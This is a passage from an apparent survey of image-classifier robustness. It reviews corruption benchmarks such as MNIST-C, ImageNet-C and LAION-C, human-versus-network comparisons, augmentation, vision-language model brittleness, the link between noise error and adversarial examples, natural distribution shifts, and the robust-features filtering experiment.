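Handwritten digits are a much easier task, and networks were already close to perfect accuracy on them. In *MNIST-C*, Mu and Gilmer (2019) tested how much of that accuracy remains under common corruptions. They started with 31 corruptions and trained networks on many combinations of them to find which caused similar failures. They then kept 15 that lower accuracy, leave the digit readable, could occur in practice and don't largely duplicate one another. Each has a single severity.

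A small convolutional network with standard training had 99.22% accuracy on clean digits, but averaged 91.21% across the clean digits and 15 corrupted versions of them. Its error rate rose about elevenfold, from 0.78% to 8.79%. Excluding the clean digits, its average accuracy was 90.68%. Two corruptions caused most of the drop. The network classified 56.33% of digits correctly when they were shifted to one side, and 67.17% when only their outlines remained. Its error rate on the other 13 corruptions averaged about 4.9%, roughly six times the clean rate.

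Mu and Gilmer then trained on the test corruptions, despite the rule against it. Further training on a single corruption brought accuracy on it to about 99%, and training on all 31 together gave an average accuracy of 98.0%. But when they trained on 30 corruptions and tested on the one left out, average accuracy rose only from 90.4% to 91.7%.

That small gain is an average of large changes in both directions. Training on thirty other kinds of corruption raised accuracy on shifted digits from 56.33% to 87.39%, perhaps because the network learned something similar from the other geometric changes. But such training lowered accuracy on rescaled digits from 96.01% to 85.40%, and on digits with an inverted stripe from 91.47% to 75.36%.

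### People and networks on the same distortions

People don't need practice on each new kind of image distortion. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) measured this in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, using 82,880 laboratory trials across twelve distortions. Each picture appeared for a fifth of a second, followed by a noise pattern that limits further processing in the brain. The person then chose among 16 everyday categories, such as dog, chair and bottle. Three networks with standard ImageNet training classified images into the same categories: GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152.

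People and networks did about equally well on greyscale or opponent-colour pictures. People did better on every other distortion, slightly better at low contrast and much better under blur and uniform noise, which adds a random amount to each pixel.

As the images became more distorted, people's answers stayed spread over the 16 categories, while the networks' answers concentrated on a few. Under strong uniform noise, ResNet-152 answered "bottle" to almost everything. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017), a forerunner of the study, suggests this may happen because networks treat the noise as part of the object's texture, whereas people see it as a layer in front of the object.

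Geirhos and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on distorted photographs. A network trained on one distortion classified images with that distortion far more accurately than people did, so neither the network's design nor SGD prevents it from learning to classify noisy images. But this learning transferred poorly to other distortions. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, performed close to chance on uniform noise, although the two look much alike to people. Networks trained on eight kinds of images at once did well on all eight but scored only 11% to 14% on a type of noise left out of training. Guessing gives about 6%, and a network trained on that noise scored above 70%. Results on MNIST-C showed the same pattern with a smaller drop.

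By 2021 the best networks had caught up with or overtaken people on most sets of altered pictures. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, tested 90 people and 52 networks on 17 sets, with 85,120 new trials. The best networks were ahead on 12 sets, including uniform noise, and people were ahead on the other five, including blur. People again had only a fifth of a second per picture, so they might have done better with more time.

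The largest improvement came from more training data. Standard convolutional networks trained on between 14 million and 940 million pictures did better than a small vision transformer trained on about one million. Convolutional networks slide small filters across a picture, while vision transformers, a newer design, divide it into square patches and process them together. The newer design also helped, because transformers did better than convolutional networks when both were trained on one million pictures.

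Equal accuracy did not mean that networks and people made the same mistakes. Two classifiers that are each right on 95% of pictures, with unrelated errors, will both be right or both be wrong on 90.5% of them by chance. Error consistency corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 0 means agreement no greater than chance, and 1 means errors on exactly the same pictures. By this measure, most networks resembled each other much more than they resembled people, even when they differed in design and training goal. CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million pictures with captions, came closer to people than most, but a substantial gap remained across the 17 sets.

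### Augmentation and its limits

Researchers without hundreds of millions of pictures can use data augmentation, which applies random changes to the training pictures and keeps their labels. Several augmentation methods greatly improved scores on ImageNet-C. AugMix chains simple changes of colour and geometry, or overlays several altered copies of a picture. Patch Gaussian adds noise inside a square patch. DeepAugment alters a picture's internal representation in a network. Augmentation can also explain gains that researchers might credit to something else. Geirhos and colleagues found in 2021 that SimCLR, a method of training without labels, gave unusually robust networks, but ordinary networks trained with the same augmentations were just as robust.

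None of these recipes has to include the benchmark's own corruptions. But Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, suspected that some used changes similar enough to those corruptions to break the spirit of the rule against training on them. For instance, overlaying several shifted copies of a picture gives a result that looks like motion blur. In a first test on CIFAR-10, networks trained with geometric changes did much better on motion blur than an ordinary network, while those trained with colour changes did no better.

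To measure the resemblance, they described each alteration t by its average effect on the features of an ordinary network:

F(t) = average over pictures x of [h(t(x)) − h(x)]

where h(x) is the list of numbers in the network's last hidden layer. They then drew 100,000 alterations from an augmentation recipe and took the smallest distance between any of them and the average effect of a corruption:

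distance = minimum over sampled alterations a of ‖F(a) − average of F(c)‖

The researchers used the minimum distance because a network needs only a few relevant examples. When they trained on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the mixture was impulse noise. They also tested 512 augmentation recipes on CIFAR-10-C. For 12 of its 15 corruptions, though not for brightness, a smaller distance went with a lower error, with a rank correlation above 0.6.

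If the gains come from resemblance, they should shrink on corruptions that resemble nothing in the recipe. Mintun and colleagues built 30 new corruptions and kept the ten whose effects differed most from those in ImageNet-C. These ten, which include sparkles, checkerboards and several unusual kinds of noise, make up ImageNet-C-bar. They chose the severities so that the new set would be about as hard as the old one for an ordinary network, and fixed the selection before seeing how the recipes performed. The table gives average error rates that are not divided by AlexNet's errors.

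| Training recipe for a ResNet-50 | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C-bar | Gain over ordinary training, old and new set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 and 2.0 points |
| Stylized ImageNet | 52.4% | 55.8% | 5.7 and 1.9 points |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 and 1.1 points |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 and 5.3 points |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 and 9.4 points |

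AugMix and Patch Gaussian are nearly tied on ImageNet-C, but on the new corruptions AugMix keeps more than half of its gain while Patch Gaussian keeps about an eighth. Results on CIFAR-10 were similar: Patch Gaussian cut the error from 27.0% to 17.0% on CIFAR-10-C, but only from 27.1% to 23.8% on the new corruptions. Broad recipes transferred better than narrow ones, which fits the idea that they are more likely to contain something close to any new corruption.

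Even the smaller gains depend on which ten corruptions are used. Without the checkerboard and one kind of noise, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian were within 0.2 points of ordinary training, and AugMix was about three points better. Fifteen corruptions are a very small sample of what can happen to a photograph. Mintun and colleagues recommend dividing the corruptions into one set for development and a dissimilar set for the final test, as engineers routinely do with images.

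### Web-scale training and LAION-C

Training on web pictures raised scores without deliberate augmentation, but those pictures may already include examples of the benchmark's blur and noise. Mintun and colleagues tested a ResNeXt-101 trained on a very large set of weakly labelled web pictures. Its error was 38.1% on ImageNet-C and 39.2% on ImageNet-C-bar, so nearly all of its lead carried over to the dissimilar corruptions. This is good evidence that web-scale training does more than supply such examples. It isn't conclusive, because Mintun and colleagues adapted their new corruptions from image filters available online, and the training set may have included pictures that people had filtered in similar ways.

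Li and colleagues designed LAION-C to leave less room for this explanation. Its six distortions are too artificial to be common anywhere:

- Mosaic replaces each tile of the picture with another photograph of similar colour.
- Glitched shifts strips of the picture sideways and separates the colour channels.
- Vertical lines redraws the picture as short, bent strokes.
- Geometric shapes covers it with hundreds of squares, circles and stars.
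- Stickers covers it with small patches cut from other photographs.
- Luminance checkerboard makes alternate squares much lighter or darker.

In the test, people and networks assign each picture to one of 16 broad categories. Each category has 273 pictures, and every distortion has five levels. The 19 human volunteers saw each picture for 2.5 seconds, far longer than in the earlier laboratory studies. They averaged 47.0%, and the best human observer scored 55.2%. An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 scored 19.9%. The best network, EVA-G, a large vision transformer with web-scale pretraining, scored 67.5%. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, general chat models from 2024, scored 54.1% and 50.2% on a sample of the pictures.

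The best networks generalised to distortions that their training data very probably lacked, but their lead over people came mainly from three of the six distortions. EVA-G scored 97.2% on the luminance checkerboard, where the best human score was 63.4%, and 81.0% on geometric shapes, where the best human score was 40.4%. On mosaics, the best human score was 58.0%, higher than that of any network in the comparison. On glitched pictures, people and the best network both scored just under 79%.

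Scores on the sticker corruption may overstate how well networks recognize partly hidden objects. The stickers hide between 66% and 92% of the object, depending on the level, yet EVA-G scored 53.4% against 35.7% for the best human observer. Li and colleagues think networks may be using whatever background is still visible. Relying on the background would produce correct answers on the test but would fail when an object appears in an unusual place.

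Network rankings on ImageNet-C and the newer LAION-C agreed only in part. Among 40 networks with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation between the two benchmarks (Kendall's τ) was 0.66, so, ignoring ties, about one pair of networks in six was ranked in the opposite order on LAION-C. ImageNet-C remains a fair test of unfamiliar corruptions mainly for networks trained only on ImageNet.

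LAION-C will lose its value in the same way if people train on it. Li and colleagues trained one vision transformer on the distorted pictures to check that they still contained enough information to be classified, and its accuracy on those with vertical lines rose from 51.2% to 93.6%.

### Vision foundation models

Many current systems build classifiers and other tools on a foundation model instead of training an image network for each task. The foundation model is a large network that turns any picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. If fog or compression changes the embedding, every tool that depends on it may perform worse.

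Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, measured how far common perturbations move a model's embeddings. They tested four CLIP models and two from Meta's DINOv2 family on pictures altered in nine ways, all of which appear in some form among ImageNet-C's corruptions. For each picture and type of alteration, they computed the embeddings of the original and several altered versions and found the smallest ball that contains them all. The embeddings have length 1, so the ball's radius ranges from 0, if the alteration leaves them unchanged, to 1, if it scatters them evenly in all directions.

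The embeddings of all six models moved enough for Liu and colleagues to call the models generally non-robust. Accuracy on altered images fell roughly linearly as the radius grew, so the movement of the embedding predicts how much accuracy a classifier loses. Frosted-glass blur reduced the accuracy of one zero-shot ImageNet classifier, which had not been trained on ImageNet's labels, by 9.4%. Further training that rewarded stable embeddings made a model more robust without making it less useful for other tasks.

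Corruption can move an image's embedding without causing an error if the embeddings of different categories stay apart. According to a review in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Bao and colleagues found that stronger corruption shrinks the spread of CLIP's embeddings, both within each category and between categories. The categories end up closer together, so a smaller disturbance is enough to make CLIP confuse them.

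### Vision-language models and the puzzle of mild damage

Models that answer questions about pictures usually contain an image network of this sort, but they can also use information learned from text. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 open models from four families, with 4 billion to 30 billion weights. It used 133 settings, made up of 42 corruptions at three severities each and seven simple changes such as mirroring. The main results cover nine of the models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMBench (869 questions) depends heavily on the picture, while MMMU-Pro (532 questions) requires more reasoning and academic knowledge. Removing the picture lowered accuracy by an average of 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro.

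Depending on the model, between 64% and 90% of the mild corruptions lowered accuracy on MMBench by at most one point, from a clean accuracy of between 85% and 91%. The exceptions caused severe losses and were not the corruptions a person would expect. Mild frosted-glass blur, which shuffles neighbouring pixels, lowered accuracy by 8.1 points on average, while a strong change in brightness lowered it by 1.6. Strong resampling, which changes the picture's resolution, did the most damage, and the worst single setting lowered the models' accuracy by between 26 and 34 points. Model size made little difference, as the smallest and largest Qwen models each had a severe loss in 3.8% of the settings.

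Saxena and colleagues suggest that vision transformers are responsible because they divide an image into patches, which shuffling or resampling pixels disrupts. Liu and colleagues' results count against this as a full explanation. They found that among CLIP models of similar size, transformers were more stable than convolutional networks, which don't use such patches, under all nine alterations, including frosted-glass blur.

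Frosted-glass blur did more harm at its mildest setting than at its strongest, so the benchmark's three settings may not form a true scale of difficulty. Some changes can also alter the right answer. Turning the picture upside down lowered the score by 10.3 points, and inverting its colours lowered it by 10.1. Saxena and colleagues kept the questions and answers fixed, but if a question asks which object is on top or what colour a car is, the original answer may no longer be correct. Part of these losses may therefore not reflect brittleness.

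On MMMU-Pro, the smallest Qwen model scored slightly higher on corrupted pictures than on clean ones, on average across the 133 settings. The gain, calculated from the published scores, was about half a point, or two or three questions out of 532. The model lost only 7.1 points when it had no picture, and Saxena and colleagues attribute the gain to how little it relied on the pictures.

Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, studied such gains more closely. They tested 13 models on their benchmark, Bench-C, which applies 19 corruptions at five severities to 849 multiple-choice questions. They used three small models to help select these from a pool of 4,000, looking for a varied set of questions on which corruption changed the models' answers most. This selection makes the effects of corruption easier to see but also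 larger than they would be on ordinary questions.

For each question they recorded the probability that the model gave to every option, as well as its final choice. One of their measures is the gap between confidence and correctness:

gap = | (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) − probability of the chosen option |

Suppose a model gives the right answer with a probability of 0.9 on a clean picture and 0.5 on a slightly blurred one. Its accuracy is unchanged, but the gap between its probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong) has grown from 0.1 to 0.5, and a little more blur may make the answer wrong. A wrong answer with a probability of 0.9 has a gap of 0.9, so the measure also detects confident errors.

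Mild corruption sometimes raised accuracy on Bench-C while making these probabilities less reliable. Some wrong answers became right, often without strong support and only at certain severities, while many answers that were already right lost support without changing. Accuracy reflects only changes in the answers, so a model can gain a few points under mild corruption and still be closer to failing on questions it used to answer securely.

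## Whether the two tests agree with each other and with natural shifts

If one weakness makes networks fail under both attacks and corruptions, fixing one failure should also help with the other. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, gave a short geometric argument that this is largely true of random noise.

### From noise to the nearest error

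Take a picture that the network classifies correctly. Suppose that the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, as it is for a linear classifier, and lies at an l2 distance d from the picture. Now add Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to every colour value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the picture across. That part is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation s, however many colour values the picture has. The network errs when it exceeds d, so the error rate μ is

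μ = Φ(−d/s), and therefore d = −s · Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number falls below t. An error rate of 1% puts the nearest error at 2.33s. The noise as a whole is far longer. Its typical length is s√n, or about 388s for the 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture, so the nearest error is some 167 times closer than a typical noisy picture. With s = 0.1 the noise is plain to see, but the nearest error is only 0.233 away. Spread evenly, that is less than a sixth of a brightness step per colour value.

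Real networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test picture, they found the noise level at which the network erred 1% of the time, then used PGD to look for the nearest error. Most results were close to the flat-boundary prediction, both for ordinary networks and for networks trained on noisy pictures. The largest departure was in Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, where the errors PGD found were further away than the noise test predicted. PGD can miss the nearest error, so the true distances may be somewhat shorter. These results suggest that adversarial examples are about as close as the error rate in noise predicts.

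For a single image, the errors that noise reveals need not be the nearest ones. Under noise with s = 0.08, one photograph of a panda was classified as a "miniature poodle" in 0.1% of draws. The formula puts the nearest poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189. But an attack free to choose any label found an error at 0.024, with the label "indri", a kind of lemur. This doesn't refute the formula, which used only the poodle errors.

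For pictures that are already noisy, the argument works without a flat boundary. If μ is below one half, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that at least half of the noisy versions of a picture lie within −s · Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error, whatever shape the set of errors has. A flat boundary keeps errors as far away as this limit allows. The five networks that Ford and colleagues tested were already close to the limit, so they could become much more robust around noisy pictures only by making fewer errors in noise.

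However, the theorem doesn't cover the clean picture in the middle. A network could make no errors near clean pictures and still fail on noisy ones, and the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues came close to doing so. It appears to have learned to round each pixel to black or white, which removes small changes completely but not large ones. Under Gaussian noise with s = 0.3, it classified 78.2% of digits correctly, against 96.9% for an ordinary network. Under pepper noise, which blackens random pixels, it classified 27.5% correctly, against 81.4% for the ordinary network.

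### Fog, contrast and the frequency account

Mu and Gilmer found that several published defences against attacks made networks significantly less accurate on MNIST-C. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports that adversarial training with an l-infinity limit also tends to reduce accuracy on MNIST-C and ImageNet-C, with especially large losses on fog and contrast.

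Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) offered an explanation in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies carry slow changes across the picture, such as a bright sky above dark ground, and high frequencies carry fine detail. Networks can use either kind. When Yin and colleagues trained and tested an ImageNet network on pictures containing only the highest frequencies, it reached 50% accuracy, although people could see almost nothing in them.

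They then added waves of a single frequency to CIFAR-10 images, each with the same l2 norm, and recorded the error rate for each frequency. An ordinary network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training and training on noise made networks much more robust to high frequencies but somewhat less robust to the very lowest. Noise has much more of its energy in high frequencies than natural images do, while fog and low contrast mostly change low frequencies. A network that has learned to ignore fine detail should therefore do better on noisy images but worse on foggy ones.

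The accuracies on CIFAR-10-C broadly fit this account. The last column shows AutoAugment, which applies a variety of image changes during training. Yin and colleagues removed brightness and contrast changes from that set.

| Pictures | Ordinary | Trained on noise | Adversarially trained | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% | 96.9% |
| Impulse noise | 54.3% | 83.1% | 68.8% | 85.6% |
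| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.5% | 80.2% | 76.2% |
| Brightness | 94.9% | 92.4% | 87.1% | 96.4% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% | 94.6% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 77.3% | 82.9% | 81.0% | 86.1% |
| mCE (ordinary network = 100) | 100 | 98 | 108 | 64 |

Adversarial training raised average accuracy by almost four points but made the mCE worse. The mCE here divides each error by the ordinary network's error, so it magnifies losses on easy corruptions. On brightness, the adversarially trained network's error was 13.0% and the ordinary network's was 5.1%, a ratio of 2.55. But the adversarially trained network already misclassified 12.8% of clean pictures, so the brightness change added only 0.2 points. Fog did more harm, lowering this network's accuracy by 14.6 points and the ordinary network's by 6.3. The effect on contrast is less clear. Ford and colleagues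 measured a loss of 15 points from adversarial training, compared with an ordinary network that scored 92.2%, while Yin and colleagues measured a loss of five.

One experiment counts against frequency as a full explanation. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same frequencies as fog. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy in the thickest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suspect that networks can't easily learn to ignore low frequencies because natural pictures carry most of their information in them. In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023), Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo add that the frequencies to which a network is sensitive depend on its dataset and design as well as its training method.

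The frequency tests also explain why removing fine detail before classification, for instance by JPEG compression, doesn't help. Attacks on an ordinary network favour high frequencies, but the network is weak at nearly all frequencies, so an attacker can use others. Adding one strong wave to every ImageNet picture, with no search and no access to the weights, pushed accuracy below 10%, although people could still recognise the objects.

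### A smaller radius

Much of the evidence against adversarial training came from networks trained to resist attacks at large radii. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) instead chose the radius to suit corruptions. A small network with standard training scored 74.5% on CIFAR-10-C. Adversarial training at the usual r = 8/255 gave 73.8%, but at r = 1/255 it gave 82.7%, and clean accuracy fell by less than two points. Adversarial training with an l2 limit of 0.1 gave 83.4%.

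The noise formula suggests how training within such a tiny radius can help against the corruptions, which change pictures by ten times as much or more. If training moves a flat boundary from d = 0.1 to d = 0.2, the error rate in noise with s = 0.05 falls from 2.3% to about 0.003%, even though a typical noisy CIFAR-10 picture is 2.8 away from the original.

Adversarial training also avoids a weakness of training on noise. In high dimensions, Gaussian noise of a given strength almost always has nearly the same length, so a network trained on it gets pictures at only one distance from the originals. Kireev and colleagues found that a network trained at s = 0.05 had its lowest loss near that strength and did worse on both cleaner and noisier pictures. Making half the training pictures clean raised its accuracy on corruptions from 80.5% to 85.0%. Ford and colleagues found even narrower learning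 on ImageNet. A noise-trained network correctly classified 57% of pictures with the strongest Gaussian noise when the noise was added directly, but only 10% of those in the published ImageNet-C files, which JPEG compression had subtly altered.

Adversarial training with a small radius has limited benefits. On a hundred ImageNet categories, it raised accuracy on corrupted images from 47.5% to at most 48.4%. On CIFAR-10-C, it still reduced accuracy under fog and contrast changes. AugMix, which involves no attacks, scored 86.6% on CIFAR-10-C, more than adversarial training did. Combining AugMix with a refined form of adversarial training gave 88.5%, so the two methods correct partly different weaknesses.

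### Photographs that differ for natural reasons

Both tests alter existing pictures by computer, but in use, classifiers are more often given unaltered photographs taken in another place or collected in another way. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, ran 204 ImageNet networks in 213 test settings, including seven sets of such photographs. One of these sets, ImageNetV2, repeats the original ImageNet collection procedure as closely as possible, yet every network did worse on it than on the original.

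More accurate networks also did better on ImageNetV2, and among ordinary networks clean accuracy predicted the new accuracy almost perfectly. Taori and colleagues therefore gave credit only for accuracy beyond that prediction:

effective robustness = accuracy on the new photographs − accuracy predicted from clean accuracy

By this measure, the standard tests predicted robustness to natural shifts poorly. Across the networks with special training or extra data, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness to corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness to attacks. The correlations may be low partly because effective robustness on ImageNetV2 varied too little to give a stable correlation. Even the better networks beat the ImageNetV2 trend by only about two points.

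Attack robustness did carry over to video, where the test scores a network on the worst of several nearly identical frames. Adversarially trained networks beat the prediction by an average of 6.7 points on one video set and 4.9 on the other. But they had lower clean accuracy, and in a direct comparison of ResNet-50 networks, adversarial training lowered accuracy on the worst frames by 8.5 points on the first set and 0.7 on the second. The benefit was clearer on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, where one adversarially trained network beat the prediction by 22.7 points and its ordinary counterpart by 5.7.

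Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, extended the comparison to more than 3,000 trained models, from nearest-neighbour methods to vision transformers. They plotted each model's accuracy on the original test set against its accuracy on a shifted one, and applied the probit transform Φ⁻¹ to both. A straight line explained 99.7% of the variation on CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected version of CIFAR-10, and 98.4% on satellite photographs from later years. On CIFAR-10-C, it explained 99.0% for fog but only 44% for Gaussian noise.

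They also proved that such a line appears in a simple case, with a linear classifier and two classes of Gaussian points in n dimensions. The shift multiplies the distance between the class centres by α and the spread of the points by γ, and also moves the centres in a random direction. Then

Φ⁻¹(accuracy after the shift) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(accuracy before it)

With α/γ = 0.7, a classifier with 95% accuracy falls to 87.5%, and one with 99% falls to 94.8%. The approximation improves in proportion to √n, because a random direction in many dimensions is almost perpendicular to the classifier's weights. An adversary who knows the weights can choose a direction that is not nearly perpendicular to them, and the linear relationship then fails. For the same reason, an attack on a linear classifier is more effective than a perturbation chosen by coin tosses. This explains how two networks with equal clean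 accuracy can perform equally well on new photographs but very differently under attack.

The proof also assumes that the shift keeps the pattern of correlations between colour values, apart from its overall scale. Independent noise on each value changes that pattern. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same correlations as CIFAR-10 pictures, the line explained 93% of the variation, compared with 44% for independent noise.

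Under some natural shifts, a model's ordinary accuracy does not predict its accuracy on the shifted data. On tissue slides from a hospital that supplied no training data, models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, the level of random guessing, to 95%. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy training data combined with irrelevant features can even make models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse on shifted data.

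### Web-scale training

In Taori and colleagues' study, training on larger and more varied data was the only intervention that helped on several of the natural test sets. One network trained on 300 million extra pictures lost 7.5 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2 instead of the expected 8.6, but another trained on the same collection showed no gain. Miller and colleagues tested two CLIP models on CIFAR-10.2 without training them on CIFAR-10, and both were slightly above the usual line relating accuracy on the two sets. Networks trained first on ImageNet and then on CIFAR-10 were more accurate on both sets but stayed on the line.

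*A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) compares 55 ImageNet networks and also finds that pretraining, with more data or without labels, significantly improves robustness to natural shifts. But among networks with the same architecture, it finds a trade-off between robustness to natural shifts and robustness to attacks. Web-scale training therefore isn't a substitute for adversarial training. Its benefits may also depend on how strong the shift is. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) finds that one model's lead over another can vanish when the same shift becomes slightly stronger, and that large pretrained models show this weakness too.

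### Between the average and the worst case

Some researchers measure how often a network fails within the attacker's radius r, instead of whether it can fail at all. A picture's probabilistic robustness is the chance that the network still classifies it correctly after a random alteration of size up to r. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used this measure to compare 13 training methods, with 229 networks on seven datasets. They conclude that adversarial training improves probabilistic robustness "for free", and usually by more than methods designed to improve it.

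That conclusion depends on which pictures are scored. Zhang and colleagues score only those that the network classifies correctly before they are altered, so their measure doesn't reflect any loss of clean accuracy. The last two columns multiply their score by clean accuracy to approximate a score over all pictures. The networks are all ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, and the alterations are uniform random noise.

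| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Stays correct, r = 0.03 | Stays correct, r = 0.12 | All pictures, r = 0.03 | All pictures, r = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0.0% | 97.6% | 47.1% | 92.6% | 44.6% |
| On uniform noise | 94.2% | 0.0% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 93.3% | 66.4% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.8% | 46.3% | 99.6% | 94.9% | 83.5% | 79.5% |

At r = 0.03 (about eight brightness steps), the adversarially trained network is the most stable, but its accuracy is about nine points lower than the ordinary network's. It becomes more accurate than the ordinary network only when the noise is much stronger, and even then a network trained on Gaussian noise matches it, with about 79.6% accuracy over all pictures at r = 0.12. Adversarial training therefore protects against random noise, but when the noise is mild, the loss of clean accuracy is larger than the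 benefit.

Another approach changes which alterations count, because size alone is a poor guide to whether the right label has changed. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, measure an alteration v of a picture x by how far it goes towards training pictures x̃ from other categories:

threat(x, v) = maximum over x̃ of [ max(v · u, 0) / (½‖x̃ − x‖₂) ], with u = (x̃ − x)/‖x̃ − x‖₂

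Muthukumar and colleagues measure the threat of a change to a picture by comparing it with 50 training pictures from each of the other categories. A threat above 1 means that the change covers more than half the distance to one of these pictures. They tested the measure on 30 kinds of corruption at five severities. Many harmless corruptions were as large in l-infinity norm as swapping the picture for one from another category, so no l-infinity radius could allow the corruptions and exclude the swaps. The threat measure separated most of these corruptions from the swaps, including strong noise and blur.

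The measure still rated severe weather and digital corruptions as a high threat. Contrast changes may score high for a geometric reason, because fading a picture towards grey removes part of the original and also brings it closer to most other pictures. A person may still recognise the object long after the measure rates the change as unsafe.

Muthukumar and colleagues also rescored six robust ImageNet networks at r = 16/255, counting only low-threat alterations. The best network's accuracy rose from 25% to 32%, and the lowest-ranked network's rose from 4% to 17%, overtaking the network above it. These figures are probably too high, because the attacks searched under the ordinary limit and they adjusted the results afterwards. An attack designed for the new limit might find more errors.

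### What one score can predict

A good score in noise is weak evidence of robustness to attacks. On CIFAR-10, Croce and colleagues use an l2 radius of 0.5. If the boundary is flat and the noise has s = 0.1, a picture has no error within that radius only if the network misclassifies fewer than about three in ten million of its noisy versions. A test with one noisy version of each of 10,000 pictures can't detect rates that small. A poor score is more informative, because if the network misclassifies 1% of a picture's noisy versions, the nearest error is at a distance of about 0.23, well inside the radius.

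If strong attacks confirm that a network has high robust accuracy on photographs, there is reason to expect its accuracy to fall only a little below its clean accuracy under noise and many kinds of blur. High robust accuracy doesn't justify expecting the same under fog, or claiming that the network will classify more corrupted pictures correctly than an ordinary network would. For new photographs like those in ImageNetV2, clean accuracy predicts a network's accuracy better than either test does.

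The noise test is also an easy check on a claimed defence. Ford and colleagues ran it on several published ImageNet defences, including JPEG compression and random resizing, that had seemed to work only because they masked gradients. None improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. If a defence seems to improve accuracy under attack but doesn't in noise, that is therefore a reason to suspect masking and to try stronger attacks. It isn't proof of masking, because the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues became more robust to small alterations while getting worse in noise.

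## Experiments on what networks learn

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested whether ordinary networks rely on non-robust features, the predictive but fragile patterns that adversarial training may suppress. We can't determine this from test scores alone, so the researchers changed the training images and observed what networks learned from them.

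They call any function f that turns a picture into a number a feature. It could measure how furry an animal is, or something that no person would notice. Suppose there are two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and f averages zero over all pictures. The feature is useful if

average of y · f(x) > 0

and it is robust if it stays useful when an attacker alters every picture in the worst way within the radius:

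average of [ min over ‖v‖ ≤ r of y · f(x + v) ] > 0

A non-robust feature helps predict the label, but a small perturbation can make it misleading. If a feature f averages 0.1 for goldfinches and −0.1 for the other class, its value gives slight evidence of the class, and a network can combine many such features into a confident answer. If an attacker can shift f by 0.5 in either direction, the average of y · f(x) can fall from 0.1 to −0.4, so that f indicates the wrong class on average. Standard training favours features only for how well they predict the label, so it does not favour a visible beak over a faint pattern that predicts equally well.

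### Filtering the training set

Nobody can list the features in a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used a network as a filter. On CIFAR-10 they proceeded as follows:

1. Train a network adversarially with an l2 radius of 0.5, and write g(x) for the list of numbers in its last hidden layer.
2. For each training picture x, pick another training picture z at random.
3. Change the colour values of z by gradient descent, over 1,000 steps, to bring g(z) close to g(x).
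4. Store the changed z with the label of x.
5. Train a new network on the stored pictures by standard training, and test it on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures.

The stored picture shares with x the features that the robust network uses. Its other features come from the random starting picture, whose class is unrelated to the label, so they shouldn't help the new network. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in place of the robust one.

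| Training method and pictures | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, r = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original pictures | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Standard, filtered through an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Standard, filtered through a robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Adversarial, original pictures | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

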